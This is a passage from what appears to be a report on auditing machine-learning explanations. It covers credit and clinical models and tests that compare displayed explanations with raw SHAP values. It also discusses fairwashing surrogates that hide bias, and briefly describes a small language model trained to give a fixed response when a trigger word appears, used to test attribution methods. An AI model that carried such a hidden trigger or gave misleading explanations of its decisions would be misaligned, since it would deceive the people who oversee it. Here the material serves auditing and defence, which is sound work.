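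Like the American rule, the European one lets a company simplify its explanation but requires it to reflect what actually happened. A list reordered by undisclosed relevance weights would probably fail under both, since it would not describe how the model used the data. The European rule also requires the company to explain how it used the data, whereas an American lender can just name a factor. It also supports two lists, because it covers both the procedure behind the decision and the changes that would have altered it.

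An expert appointed by the Austrian court that referred the case had proposed a much more detailed disclosure. It included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. These intervals would reveal age bands like those that made Ann's age look unimportant in the earlier example. The expert also wanted CK to see scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation's accuracy.

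Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judgment also prohibits national laws like Austria's, which denied access as a general rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

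## Tests that compare a displayed explanation with the model

A rule against leaving out a principal reason is hard to enforce unless somebody can check the notice against the model. The easiest checks compare the displayed explanation with the raw one. Others rerun the model on changed inputs, and the most thorough apply the whole display process to a model with a known defect.

### Comparing the display with the raw explanation

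With the raw attributions, a checker can see how far each feature moved in the ranking, find the largest omitted feature and calculate the displayed share. The table gives these results for three edits of the loan list.

| Edit | Largest fall in rank | Largest omitted feature | Displayed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, all ten features shown | Postcode, first to fourth | None | 100% |
| 5 percent threshold, no weights | None | A shopping indicator, 0.015 | 79% |
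| Weights, top three shown | Postcode, first to fourth and off the list | Postcode, 0.15 | 43% |

No single column is enough to detect all three edits. The displayed share stays at 100 percent when weights reorder a list without shortening it. When a threshold removes many small features, the largest omitted feature looks trivial unless the checker groups related features first.

The clearest warning sign is an omitted feature with a larger attribution than a displayed one. In the last row, the applicant sees income but not postcode, which has a larger attribution. A threshold on the raw attributions can't produce this, so someone must also have weighted or filtered the list. A rank correlation is a much weaker signal, because it is 0.91 between the raw and weighted orders of all ten features even though the most influential feature is no longer first.

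These comparisons depend on the raw explanation being right. They would not flag the small attribution for Ann's age, because the lender banded the ages before it ran SHAP. They can't be used on the bail rules or the diabetes rules, which have no raw attributions. A change in rank also means little if two runs of the same method differ by as much, so the checker should repeat the raw calculation several times.

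### Removing features and running the model again

A checker who can run the model doesn't need raw attributions. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two tests for explanations that pick out part of a text. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for its original prediction and $R$ the set of features in the explanation. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R)$$

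Here $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input without the displayed features and $x_R$ is the input with only those features. If the displayed features mattered, removing them should lower the score a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. If they were enough to produce the prediction, keeping only them should lower the score very little, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name.

A loan model needs a value for every feature, so a tester cannot delete a feature the way they can delete a word from a text. Here, "removing" a feature means replacing its value with the average applicant's, which matches the baseline.

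| List | Risk after removing its features | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only its features | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed: missed payments, debt ratio, income | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Raw top three: postcode, missed payments, debt ratio | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Three features at random, on average | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

At the bank's cut-off of 0.40, removing the top three features in the raw list reverses the refusal, and keeping only those three preserves it. Neither happens with the displayed list, whose scores are closer to those of randomly chosen features than to the raw list's.

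The scores depend on the model as well as the explanation, so random lists are a useful baseline. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found an average comprehensiveness of 0.058 for words ranked at random, 0.129 for words ranked by attention (the weight a neural network gives each word while processing the text) and 0.187 for words ranked by LIME. The attention ranking agreed better with the passages that people had marked as evidence, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, out of a maximum of 1. Someone who chose between the two by asking readers would therefore have picked attention, even though it scored lower on comprehensiveness.

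The result also depends on how many features the tester removes. If the bank showed four features instead of three, the weighted and raw lists would contain the same four in different orders, and both would score 0.33 on comprehensiveness because the test ignores order within the list. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average the score over several list lengths. For lists of one to four loan features, the averages differ again, at 0.188 for the weighted order and 0.255 for the raw one.

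In the loan model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency give the same information. The model only adds up separate effects, so the two scores always sum to 0.42, and dividing the displayed list's 0.18 by 0.42 gives its displayed share of 43 percent. The tests are more informative when features interact or when there are no raw attributions. For the diabetes tool, a tester could take a flagged patient whose rule mentions a high body mass index and an ACE inhibitor, set the index to average, delete the prescription and run the predictor again. If the predicted risk hardly changed, the rule did not describe the reason for the flag.

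Both tests can fail when effects in opposite directions cancel out. In the version of the loan model with recent credit applications (0.12) and long employment (−0.12), a list of the original ten features gets a sufficiency score of zero, the best possible, because resetting the two omitted features together doesn't change the output. Yet each has a larger effect than missed payments, which resetting them one at a time would reveal.

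### Testing the numbers

Removal tests use only the names on a list. If the list also has numbers, a tester can check whether they predict what the model does. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, called the average squared error of such predictions infidelity:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

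The tester subtracts a change $I$ from the input and compares the resulting fall in the output with the fall that the explanation $\phi$ predicts, then repeats this for many changes. Here $\phi$ gives each feature's effect per unit of change. A SHAP value instead covers a feature's whole distance from the baseline, so the predicted fall is the sum of the SHAP values of the features the tester resets to the baseline.

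Suppose the bank displays all ten weighted features with their rescaled percentages. Postcode is listed at 7 percent, which a reader would take to mean about 0.03 of the total 0.42. Resetting postcode alone lowers the risk by 0.15, so the list understates its effect by about 0.12. But resetting all ten features together lowers the risk by 0.42, which matches the list's total, so a tester who tried only that change would give the edited list a perfect score.

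Yeh and colleagues proved in general that if the only change is a jump to one fixed baseline, every explanation whose attributions sum to the resulting difference in output has zero infidelity. For other sets of changes, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the gradient (the slope of the model's output at the input) when the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, Occlusion-1 when one feature at a time is set to zero, and Shapley values when the groups of features changed follow a certain distribution. The choice of changes can therefore determine which method scores best, so a tester should fix that choice before seeing any scores.

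They also measured how much an explanation varies when the input changes slightly. An explanation that never varies gets a perfect score, so a bank could get one by telling every refused applicant that the reason was missed payments.

### Changing correlated features separately

Some tests need only ordinary cases. Dasgupta and colleagues define consistency as how often cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. They define sufficiency, a term DeYoung and colleagues use differently, as how often cases to which an explanation applies get the same prediction, whether or not they received that explanation. If the explanation for labelling one picture "savannah" is that it contains a zebra, the model should label other pictures with zebras "savannah" too. A tester can estimate both measures from past cases if explanations repeat, but not if each applicant gets a unique list of decimals,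 because then no two cases share an explanation.

SHAP values and their baseline add up to the model's prediction. If someone shortens the list of values or converts it to percentages, the displayed numbers are no longer guaranteed to add up to the prediction, and applicants with quite different scores can receive the same display.

But as the bail paper's proof showed, no test on ordinary cases can distinguish between two features that always change together. The misleading explanation in that proof would score perfectly on both of Dasgupta and colleagues' measures.

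Changing the features separately solves this problem. The tester takes a real defendant's record, changes only the race and runs the model again. The tailored bail explanation never mentions race, so it implies that the prediction will not change for anyone. But the real model could switch from "not risky" to "risky" for a man who has no convictions and doesn't pay rent. One such case would show that the model uses race directly. A thousand cases without a change would be good evidence that it doesn't, though it could still use race for some untested combination of features.

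The usual objection is that this produces people who could not exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Sarpong and Commey point out that a model never learned from such inputs, so its answers there are extrapolation. They cite work showing that an explanation can seem faithful in a removal test merely because the model breaks down on strange inputs. Such inputs are easy to create with credit data. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) reached 652 features partly by adding indicators for missing and extreme values, and changing a balance without its indicators creates a record that contradicts itself.

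Shuffling a feature's values among people, a common way to measure its importance, has the same weakness. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) notes that if a model uses two strongly correlated features together, shuffling one also destroys the pattern between them. The shuffled feature's importance can then stay high even when the other feature contains nearly the same information. *TRIP* (2025) describes a statistical test for whether extrapolation has inflated these scores.

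One way to keep the changed inputs realistic is to draw the new value from people who resemble the case in other respects. This requires a second model of how the features depend on one another, and Sarpong and Commey note that someone must verify that model too. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the choice of whether to keep inputs realistic as one between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data". The restricted shuffles in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* were better at identifying the variables that had generated the data, which are not necessarily the ones a model relies on.

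Requiring realistic inputs can make it impossible to test for a hidden feature. If two features coincide for everybody, no realistic input separates them, so the test can't expose a misleading explanation. The objection to unrealistic inputs is stronger against claims about how much a feature matters. A large change in output for an impossible person shows that the model's formula contains the feature, but not that the feature affects decisions about real people to the same extent.

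A tester can often find changes that are unusual but possible. For example, an applicant who has just moved can have a new postcode and an old repayment record, and defendants of different races can have the same criminal record. FinRegLab instead used similar real applicants to test the reasons that software gave for credit refusals. Real applicants always have possible combinations of features, but with 652 features, few pairs will differ in only one, and correlated features will usually differ together.

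### Planting a feature that experts would discount

All these tests check whether a displayed explanation fits a model whose workings the tester doesn't know. In a planted-feature test, the tester instead uses a model they have built to depend on a particular feature.

A hospital could try this on the diabetes tool. It would copy the patient records, blank the smoking field for most patients who later received a diagnosis, and train the predictor on the altered copy. It would then fill in the field for some flagged patients, leave the rest of their records unchanged, and confirm that their predicted risk falls. Next it would run the full display process, including the specialist's screening, without telling the specialist what it had changed. The predictor depends on the blank field, so the field should appear among the displayed reasons. A specialist who keeps only clinically meaningful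 values would remove it, and the tool would fail the test. The hospital should also run the process on the unaltered records, because a display that mentioned smoking for everyone would pass the test whether or not the predictor relied on the blank field.

Varying the strength of the planted feature shows how large an effect the display can hide. In the loan example, the bank gives postcode a weight of 0.1 and shows the top three features, the third of which is income, at 0.03 after weighting. Postcode would have to add more than 0.30 to this applicant's risk to appear. An effect of 0.20 would therefore stay hidden, although it is enough to get an otherwise average applicant refused.

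The bail experiment in effect included a planted-feature test, with race as the planted feature. This kind of test covers the whole process, so it can also detect edits made before the raw explanation exists, such as grouping ages into bands.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, made pictures with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a model on them to tell birds from dogs. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the model chose the matching animal 97 percent of the time, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the backgrounds. The attribution methods they tested highlighted the background.

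People were less reliable. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling models that recognise dog breeds, and to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model for sale. With two of the three attribution methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the highlighting was not where they had expected, but some still recommended the defective model. Readers can therefore see a planted feature in an explanation and still not draw the right conclusion.

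More recent work tests explanations on many kinds of model built to have known behavior. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, so that they knew the correct attributions, and used them as unit tests for explanation methods. In one network, some features raised the score of every class equally and so could not affect the prediction. The implementation of the DeepLIFT method in Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods, gave these features large attributions. It applied a normalization step at the wrong point, and correcting this reduced the error to zero.

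They also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. A method that deletes one word at a time put all of its attribution on the trigger, for a score of 1.00. A sampling estimate of Shapley values scored 0.67, and KernelSHAP, another common way to estimate them, scored 0.14. A planted feature may therefore be missing from a display because the explanation method did not detect it. The tester needs the raw explanation from the same run to tell whether the method missed the feature or a later edit removed it.

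In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) avoided impossible inputs by limiting each of three features to values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. They trained a neural network on this data, lowered one feature at a time by one step, and treated the change in output as that feature's correct importance. The gradient scored 0.98 for agreement with these importances, where 1 is a perfect match, while KernelSHAP scored 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

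This comparison favors the gradient over SHAP because a step of 0.01 measures the slope of the output, which is what the gradient gives. KernelSHAP measured how much each feature contributed compared with a value of zero, and it may have done that accurately and still scored badly here. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recommend synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications, not as a replacement. A planted-feature test covers only the features someone thought to plant, and its result applies to the test model, not the one in use.

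### Why good tests can disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that disagreement between tests can have causes other than noise or poor measurement. They build a model with four yes-or-no features that gives the case to be explained a score of 20, and compare three explanations for that case. The removal tests use each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

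| Explanation | Two highest features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one test. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Explanation A gives these same numbers, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 do little without the others, and keeping only those two leaves a score of 1. Removing them leaves 6, while removing features 3 and 4 leaves only 1, so explanation C scores best on comprehensiveness.

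The two removal tests can disagree only if a model's features interact. The loan model just adds up the effects of its features, so a list that scores higher on one test scores higher by the same amount on the other.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that each test correctly measures something different. A list of features doesn't show whether its designer means that the prediction depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. A set of attributions can likewise be meant as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, as a ranking, or only as a way of choosing the top few. Whether an explanation is faithful has no single answer until someone specifies which meaning is intended.

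They apply this to Nair and colleagues' method of choosing the reasons for a credit refusal. The purpose and rules of the notice determine some choices. For example, both support using a reference close to the approval line, because applicants want to know where they fell short. The method allows such a reference.

How to treat joint effects is harder to settle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency and credit inquiries affect the odds separately.

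| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the credit bureau had misreported how much credit the applicant was using, the notice would give them no reason to check that entry.

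The removal tests also give conflicting results on this example. A notice that names high credit use and delinquency scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing both lowers the log odds by 7, compared with 5.5 for delinquency and inquiries. Naming delinquency and inquiries scores better on sufficiency, because they account for 5.5 by themselves, while high credit use and delinquency account for only 3 once the short history is removed.

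Ranking factors by how much the score changes when each improves alone would not always work either. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would attribute none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues ask lenders that rank factors by Shapley values to justify defining "principal reasons" as the factors with the largest shares of the difference in scores, since the regulation does not contain that definition. They do not propose a replacement rule.

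### Choosing the claim before the test

A designer therefore has to state what a display is meant to show before anyone can test it. The bank's list of three features could have several headings, and each would need a different test.

| What the bank says about the three features | Check | Edited list | Raw top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had the largest effects on your score | Look for a larger omitted feature | Fails, postcode is larger | Passes |
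| Without them we would have approved you | Remove them | Fails, risk is 0.44 | Passes, risk is 0.32 |
| They were enough for a refusal | Keep only them | Fails, risk is 0.38 | Passes, risk is 0.50 |
| Our credit staff consider them the most useful to know | Ask the staff | Passes if they agree | Fails if they prefer the edited list |

The edited list fails every check on the model. It can pass only the last check, which is not about the model. The raw list's first pass depends on whether "feature" includes groups of features. If it does, the raw list fails that check too, because shopping habits as a group had a larger effect than the debt ratio.

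The bank should choose the heading before running the checks. Otherwise it can always find a heading that the list satisfies, and an applicant who wanted to know why the bank refused the loan may get a true answer to a different question.

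## Records and access an outside checker needs

Almost all of these checks need the raw attributions or the model, and a refused applicant usually has neither. Suppose the bank's edited list gives missed payments 50%, debt ratio 33% and income 17%. Another bank, whose model used only those three features, could send the same notice without editing anything, so the applicant cannot tell from the notice alone whether the list was edited.

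*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but gives another reason. Someone at the door can check that the stated reason applies to them, but not that the bouncer would turn away everyone else it applies to. Anti-discrimination groups therefore send several testers who differ only in the suspected characteristic.

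Refused applicants could pool their notices and look for contradictions, but they would need a great many notices. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, treat an explanation as a simple rule that holds for a region of similar cases. To test it, a checker needs other cases from the same region. If the region contains only people on the same side of the median as the applicant for each of 20 independent features, it covers about one person in a million. A pool of 10,000 applicants would then have about a 1 percent chance of containing anyone else covered by that applicant's explanation. The paper concludes that groups of users cannot check such explanations when a model has many features, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Its results cover LIME but not SHAP, which does not define a region.

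### What each level of access adds

Each row of the table adds something to what the checker has in the rows above.

| What the checker has | What the checker can do | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The displayed list | Confirm the stated facts about the applicant | Any edit |
| The raw list | Find omitted features and changes in order | Reasons for the changes, and any grouping before the calculation |
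| The weights, thresholds and exclusions, with their authors and reasons | Rebuild the display and question the people who chose the settings | Whether the raw list describes the model |
| The ability to query the model | Change inputs and repeat the explanation | Whether customers get the same model |
| The model and its data | Replay past decisions and repeat every step | Effects that nobody thinks to test |

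A checker can often work out the relative weights by comparing the weighted list with the raw one. In the weighted list of all ten loan features, postcode's value is one sixth that of missed payments. In the raw list, it is five thirds. Dividing one sixth by five thirds gives 0.1, which is postcode's weight relative to that of missed payments. But this only works for features on both lists. If postcode is missing from the display, the checker needs the settings to find out whether a low weight, a threshold or a filter removed it.

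A checker can also test some of the reasons behind the settings. The credit officer called postcode a weak predictor, so the bank could measure how much accuracy the model loses without it.

*XAudit* (2022) analyses an auditor who queries a confidential model and gets an explanation with each answer. It finds counterfactual explanations extremely helpful for identifying the features the model is sensitive to. A search like KICE's, with a large penalty on unfamiliar features, would mislead the auditor about the model's sensitivity, so the auditor should run the search independently. The auditor also has to ask the right question, as the law students did when they asked about race.

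A checker who has the model and its data can rerun logged applications and compare the results with the decisions customers received. A mismatch would suggest that the bank handed over a different model from the one it uses.

### A record for one edited explanation

A record of the loan refusal could look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Case | Application 1047, decided March 3, 2026 |
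| Model | Credit risk model 4.2, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Input | The ten feature values as the model received them |
| Result | Risk 0.62, refused (cut-off 0.40) |
| Method | SHAP, baseline 0.20 (average applicant), no grouping or banding |
| Raw attributions | Postcode 0.15, missed payments 0.09, debt ratio 0.06, income 0.03, six shopping indicators 0.015 each |
| Weights | 0.1 for postcode and shopping indicators, 1 for the rest. Set by a credit officer on January 12, 2026. Reason: "weak predictors". No analysis attached |
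| Threshold | Top three after weighting. Set by the app design team on February 2, 2026. Reason: fits a phone screen |
| Exclusions | None |
| Display | "Main reasons for our decision": missed payments, debt ratio, income |
| Coverage | Displayed share 43 percent. Largest omitted feature: postcode, 0.15 |

Postcode has the largest effect, but it is missing from the list headed as the main reasons. A checker can also see from the record that the weights moved postcode from first place to fourth, and the limit of three reasons then cut it from the list. Two teams made these choices separately, weeks apart, and neither choice alone would have removed it.

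For the diabetes tool, the entry for exclusions would list the 2,186 rules that the specialist's filter removed.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that lenders keep a signed record of every decision. The record holds the inputs, prediction, attributions, model identity, policy version and time, but has no separate entry for edits made to the attributions for display. Lenders link digital fingerprints of the records in a chain, so an auditor can detect later changes. The paper's prototype produced 10,000 records in about 0.12 seconds, so computing time is a weak reason not to keep them. Kareem and Çeliktaş also want lenders to commit to their assumptions before deployment, because a lender could otherwise choose whichever explanation method made its decisions look least biased.

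Their design depends on the lender entering honest information. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) describes the same weakness in a fraud-detection system that stores its results on a blockchain. The blockchain preserves whatever the server submits, including a fabricated explanation.

### Who should hold what

A notice with the displayed share and a line about postcode would be enough for an applicant, who could request the raw list. The bank would keep the full record, and a regulator or court could demand it along with access to the model.

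Companies may object that this would expose trade secrets. One applicant's attributions reveal little about a model, but attributions for thousands of applicants could help a competitor copy it. A bank could therefore give applicants their own lists and reserve unlimited queries for a regulator. In the European case about CK's refused phone contract, the result the company had given her didn't match the actual profiling. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the right of access covers such a discrepancy.

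Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing data than to sharing attributions, because the background sample for SHAP contains other people's financial or medical records. An applicant needs only a summary of the comparison group, such as its averages, while an auditor can examine individual records on the company's premises. The applicant's copy can also give a staff member's job title instead of a name.

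The usual objection to full records is that the detail would overwhelm people. Showing a simple display backed by the full record answers this only if the display is not misleading by itself, since most people will never open the record. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that refusal notices can't discourage discrimination if a lender may state an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. A regulator could make such substitutions risky by inspecting a random sample of records.

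### What the CLIX-M checklist asks for

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) covers some of this documentation in 14 items for people who develop or evaluate explanations in clinical decision support. Developers first state what the explanations are for. Clinicians or other users then rate them on four-point scales for relevance, coherence with medical knowledge, and actionability (how well they support a decision). Developers also report how correct, certain and consistent the explanations are, whether they combined several methods, whether the explanations capture causes, and how they relate to patients' histories. The other items cover bias, the model's errors, interpretation of the findings, and limitations.

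Weighting or thresholding an explanation by domain knowledge could raise its ratings for relevance and actionability. According to a note in the checklist, "only highly relevant, actionable variables should be displayed" on dashboards, with others as optional context. Brankovic and colleagues give the example of length of stay. A long stay signals a higher risk that a patient will deteriorate, but a clinician can do nothing about it. If a model relied mainly on length of stay, a dashboard that followed the advice could omit the main reason for a warning, and clinicians would probably rate the shortened list higher.

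The bias item offers some protection because it calls for developers to check for disproportionately high importance in features such as length of stay, age, race and gender. A feature missing from the dashboard may therefore still appear in their report. Brankovic and colleagues also advise against adding the clinical ratings together. In one of their examples, a developer reports that explanations agreed with the ground truth only 40 percent of the time, even though an expert considered the main features clinically relevant. Reporting both results keeps the expert's favorable rating from hiding the low agreement.

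The correctness item is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. For images, the suggested measure is how well the highlighted area matches regions known to be medically relevant. Suppose a model recognises pneumonia by a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful explanation would highlight the label and score badly, while an edited one that highlighted the lung would score well. The consistency item compares explanations across methods and settings, but it doesn't compare the displayed explanation with the raw one.

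The checklist has no item for listing the features a dashboard leaves out or how much they contributed. Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and plan to consult more experts, so they could still add items for the share of the total contribution that the dashboard shows and for the largest omitted feature. Clinicians could also rate the relevance of each feature in the raw list before anyone edits it. A low rating would then be a warning about the model, as the word "Posting" was, rather than a reason to shorten the list.

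### When the raw explanation is wrong

Comparing a displayed explanation with the raw one helps only if the raw one is right, and SHAP values can be wrong if they are estimated from too few combinations of features. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents an algorithm that computes exact SHAP values for neural networks, or proves upper and lower bounds on them. A checker could use it to find sampling errors, but not to detect an unsuitable baseline or ages that were already grouped into bands.

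Surrogates can mislead too, as the tailored bail explanation did. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how easily someone could give an unfair model a fair-looking surrogate. They trained several kinds of model on four datasets, then looked for logistic regressions that imitated each model but were at most half as unfair. They used four measures of unfairness. The table shows the models' gaps on one, the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, and its last column covers all four.

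| Dataset | Groups compared | Gap in the models' predictions | Surrogates' agreement with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Women and men | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
| Bank marketing | Ages 30–60 and all others | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Black and white defendants | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Credit card default | Women and men | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

The result for credit card default means little, because there was almost no gap to hide in those models. On the other datasets, the surrogates hid a substantial part of the unfairness. Even the lower agreement on the reoffending data would not necessarily reveal that a surrogate was hiding unfairness, since surrogates built without the fairness limit agreed with the models only slightly better.

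Surrogates agreed with their original models about as often on cases that Aïvodji and colleagues had not used to build them, so testing on new cases would expose few of them. Some surrogates also matched other models trained on the same data. One agreed with its original model on 95 percent of cases and with three others on 93 to 95 percent. But the limit on this surrogate was loose, because it allowed a gap of 5 points when the models' own gap was about 6.

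A checker who has the model's decisions and knows each person's group can calculate the gap between groups directly and ignore the surrogate. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest another check, which is to find the lowest unfairness that any surrogate could show at a given level of agreement with the model. If that minimum is far below the model's own unfairness, a fair-looking surrogate is no evidence that the model is fair.

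People can also build models that mislead explanation methods. Partly for this reason, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a review of more than 300 publications, that auditors who rely only on explanations of a model's outputs can never certify that its reasoning is fair. They say such an audit gives "a lower bound on fairness, not a certificate". But they also say that a profoundly unfair system could pass, so even "lower bound" overstates what passing shows. They still recommend these audits because failures can reveal real problems.

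Popoola and Sheppard expect stronger guarantees from inspecting a model's weights, training data and internal representations. But even this can't fully show how the model would have treated someone from another group without assumptions about what causes what. In a simulation by Kareem and Çeliktaş, gender directly affected loan approval. Their method found that 43 percent of decisions depended on this forbidden effect when it used a correct causal diagram, but 1.2 percent when the diagram omitted the effect, and the lender could have signed and stored either result.

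### Proof that a computation followed a declared procedure

A lender might also claim to use an explanation method without running it properly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets an applicant check this while the model stays secret. The lender first publishes a commitment, a string that binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof with each explanation, which shows that a calculation is correct without disclosing the secret numbers in it.

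The system uses LIME, which fits a linear formula to the model's predictions for random variants of the application. A bank could keep rerunning it until the variants gave a convenient answer. To prevent this, the bank commits to a random number in advance, the applicant supplies another, and the software generates the variants from their sum. The proof covers the model's prediction for each variant. It also shows that the fitted formula is close to the best possible one, because checking this is quicker than repeating the fitting inside the proof.

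Yadav and colleagues tested this on three datasets with 14 to 23 features, using 300 variants and explanations of five features. For neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests in the study had only five or six trees, so these times are a poor guide to how long proofs would take for a credit model with hundreds of features.

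Alternatively, a specialized processor can run the model in an isolated area and sign a report identifying the code it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends partly on trust in the hardware vendor's system for signing reports.

Proofs can also cover a model's overall behavior. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a design in which a bank proves to its supervisor that measures such as fairness gaps stay within agreed limits, without revealing the model or the data. Such a proof would concern the model's own fairness gap, so a fair-looking surrogate could not hide it. For fairness gaps, though, the bank supplies the summary counts used in the proof, so the proof depends on those counts being accurate.

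A valid proof from *ExpProof* shows that the bank used the committed model for both the prediction and the explanation, and that it followed the declared method with the declared settings. It does not show that the method is good or that the model is fair. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could still train a biased model to produce innocuous explanations, and that ruling this out would also require a proof about the training.

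The bank in the loan example could declare its whole procedure, including the weight of 0.1 for postcode and the limit of three features, and extend the proof to cover those steps. Every refused applicant could then receive a valid proof with a list that left out the main reason. If the bank declared only the method for computing the raw list, the proof would not cover the shortened list that applicants see. Either way, someone would still have to read the settings and judge whether they were reasonable.
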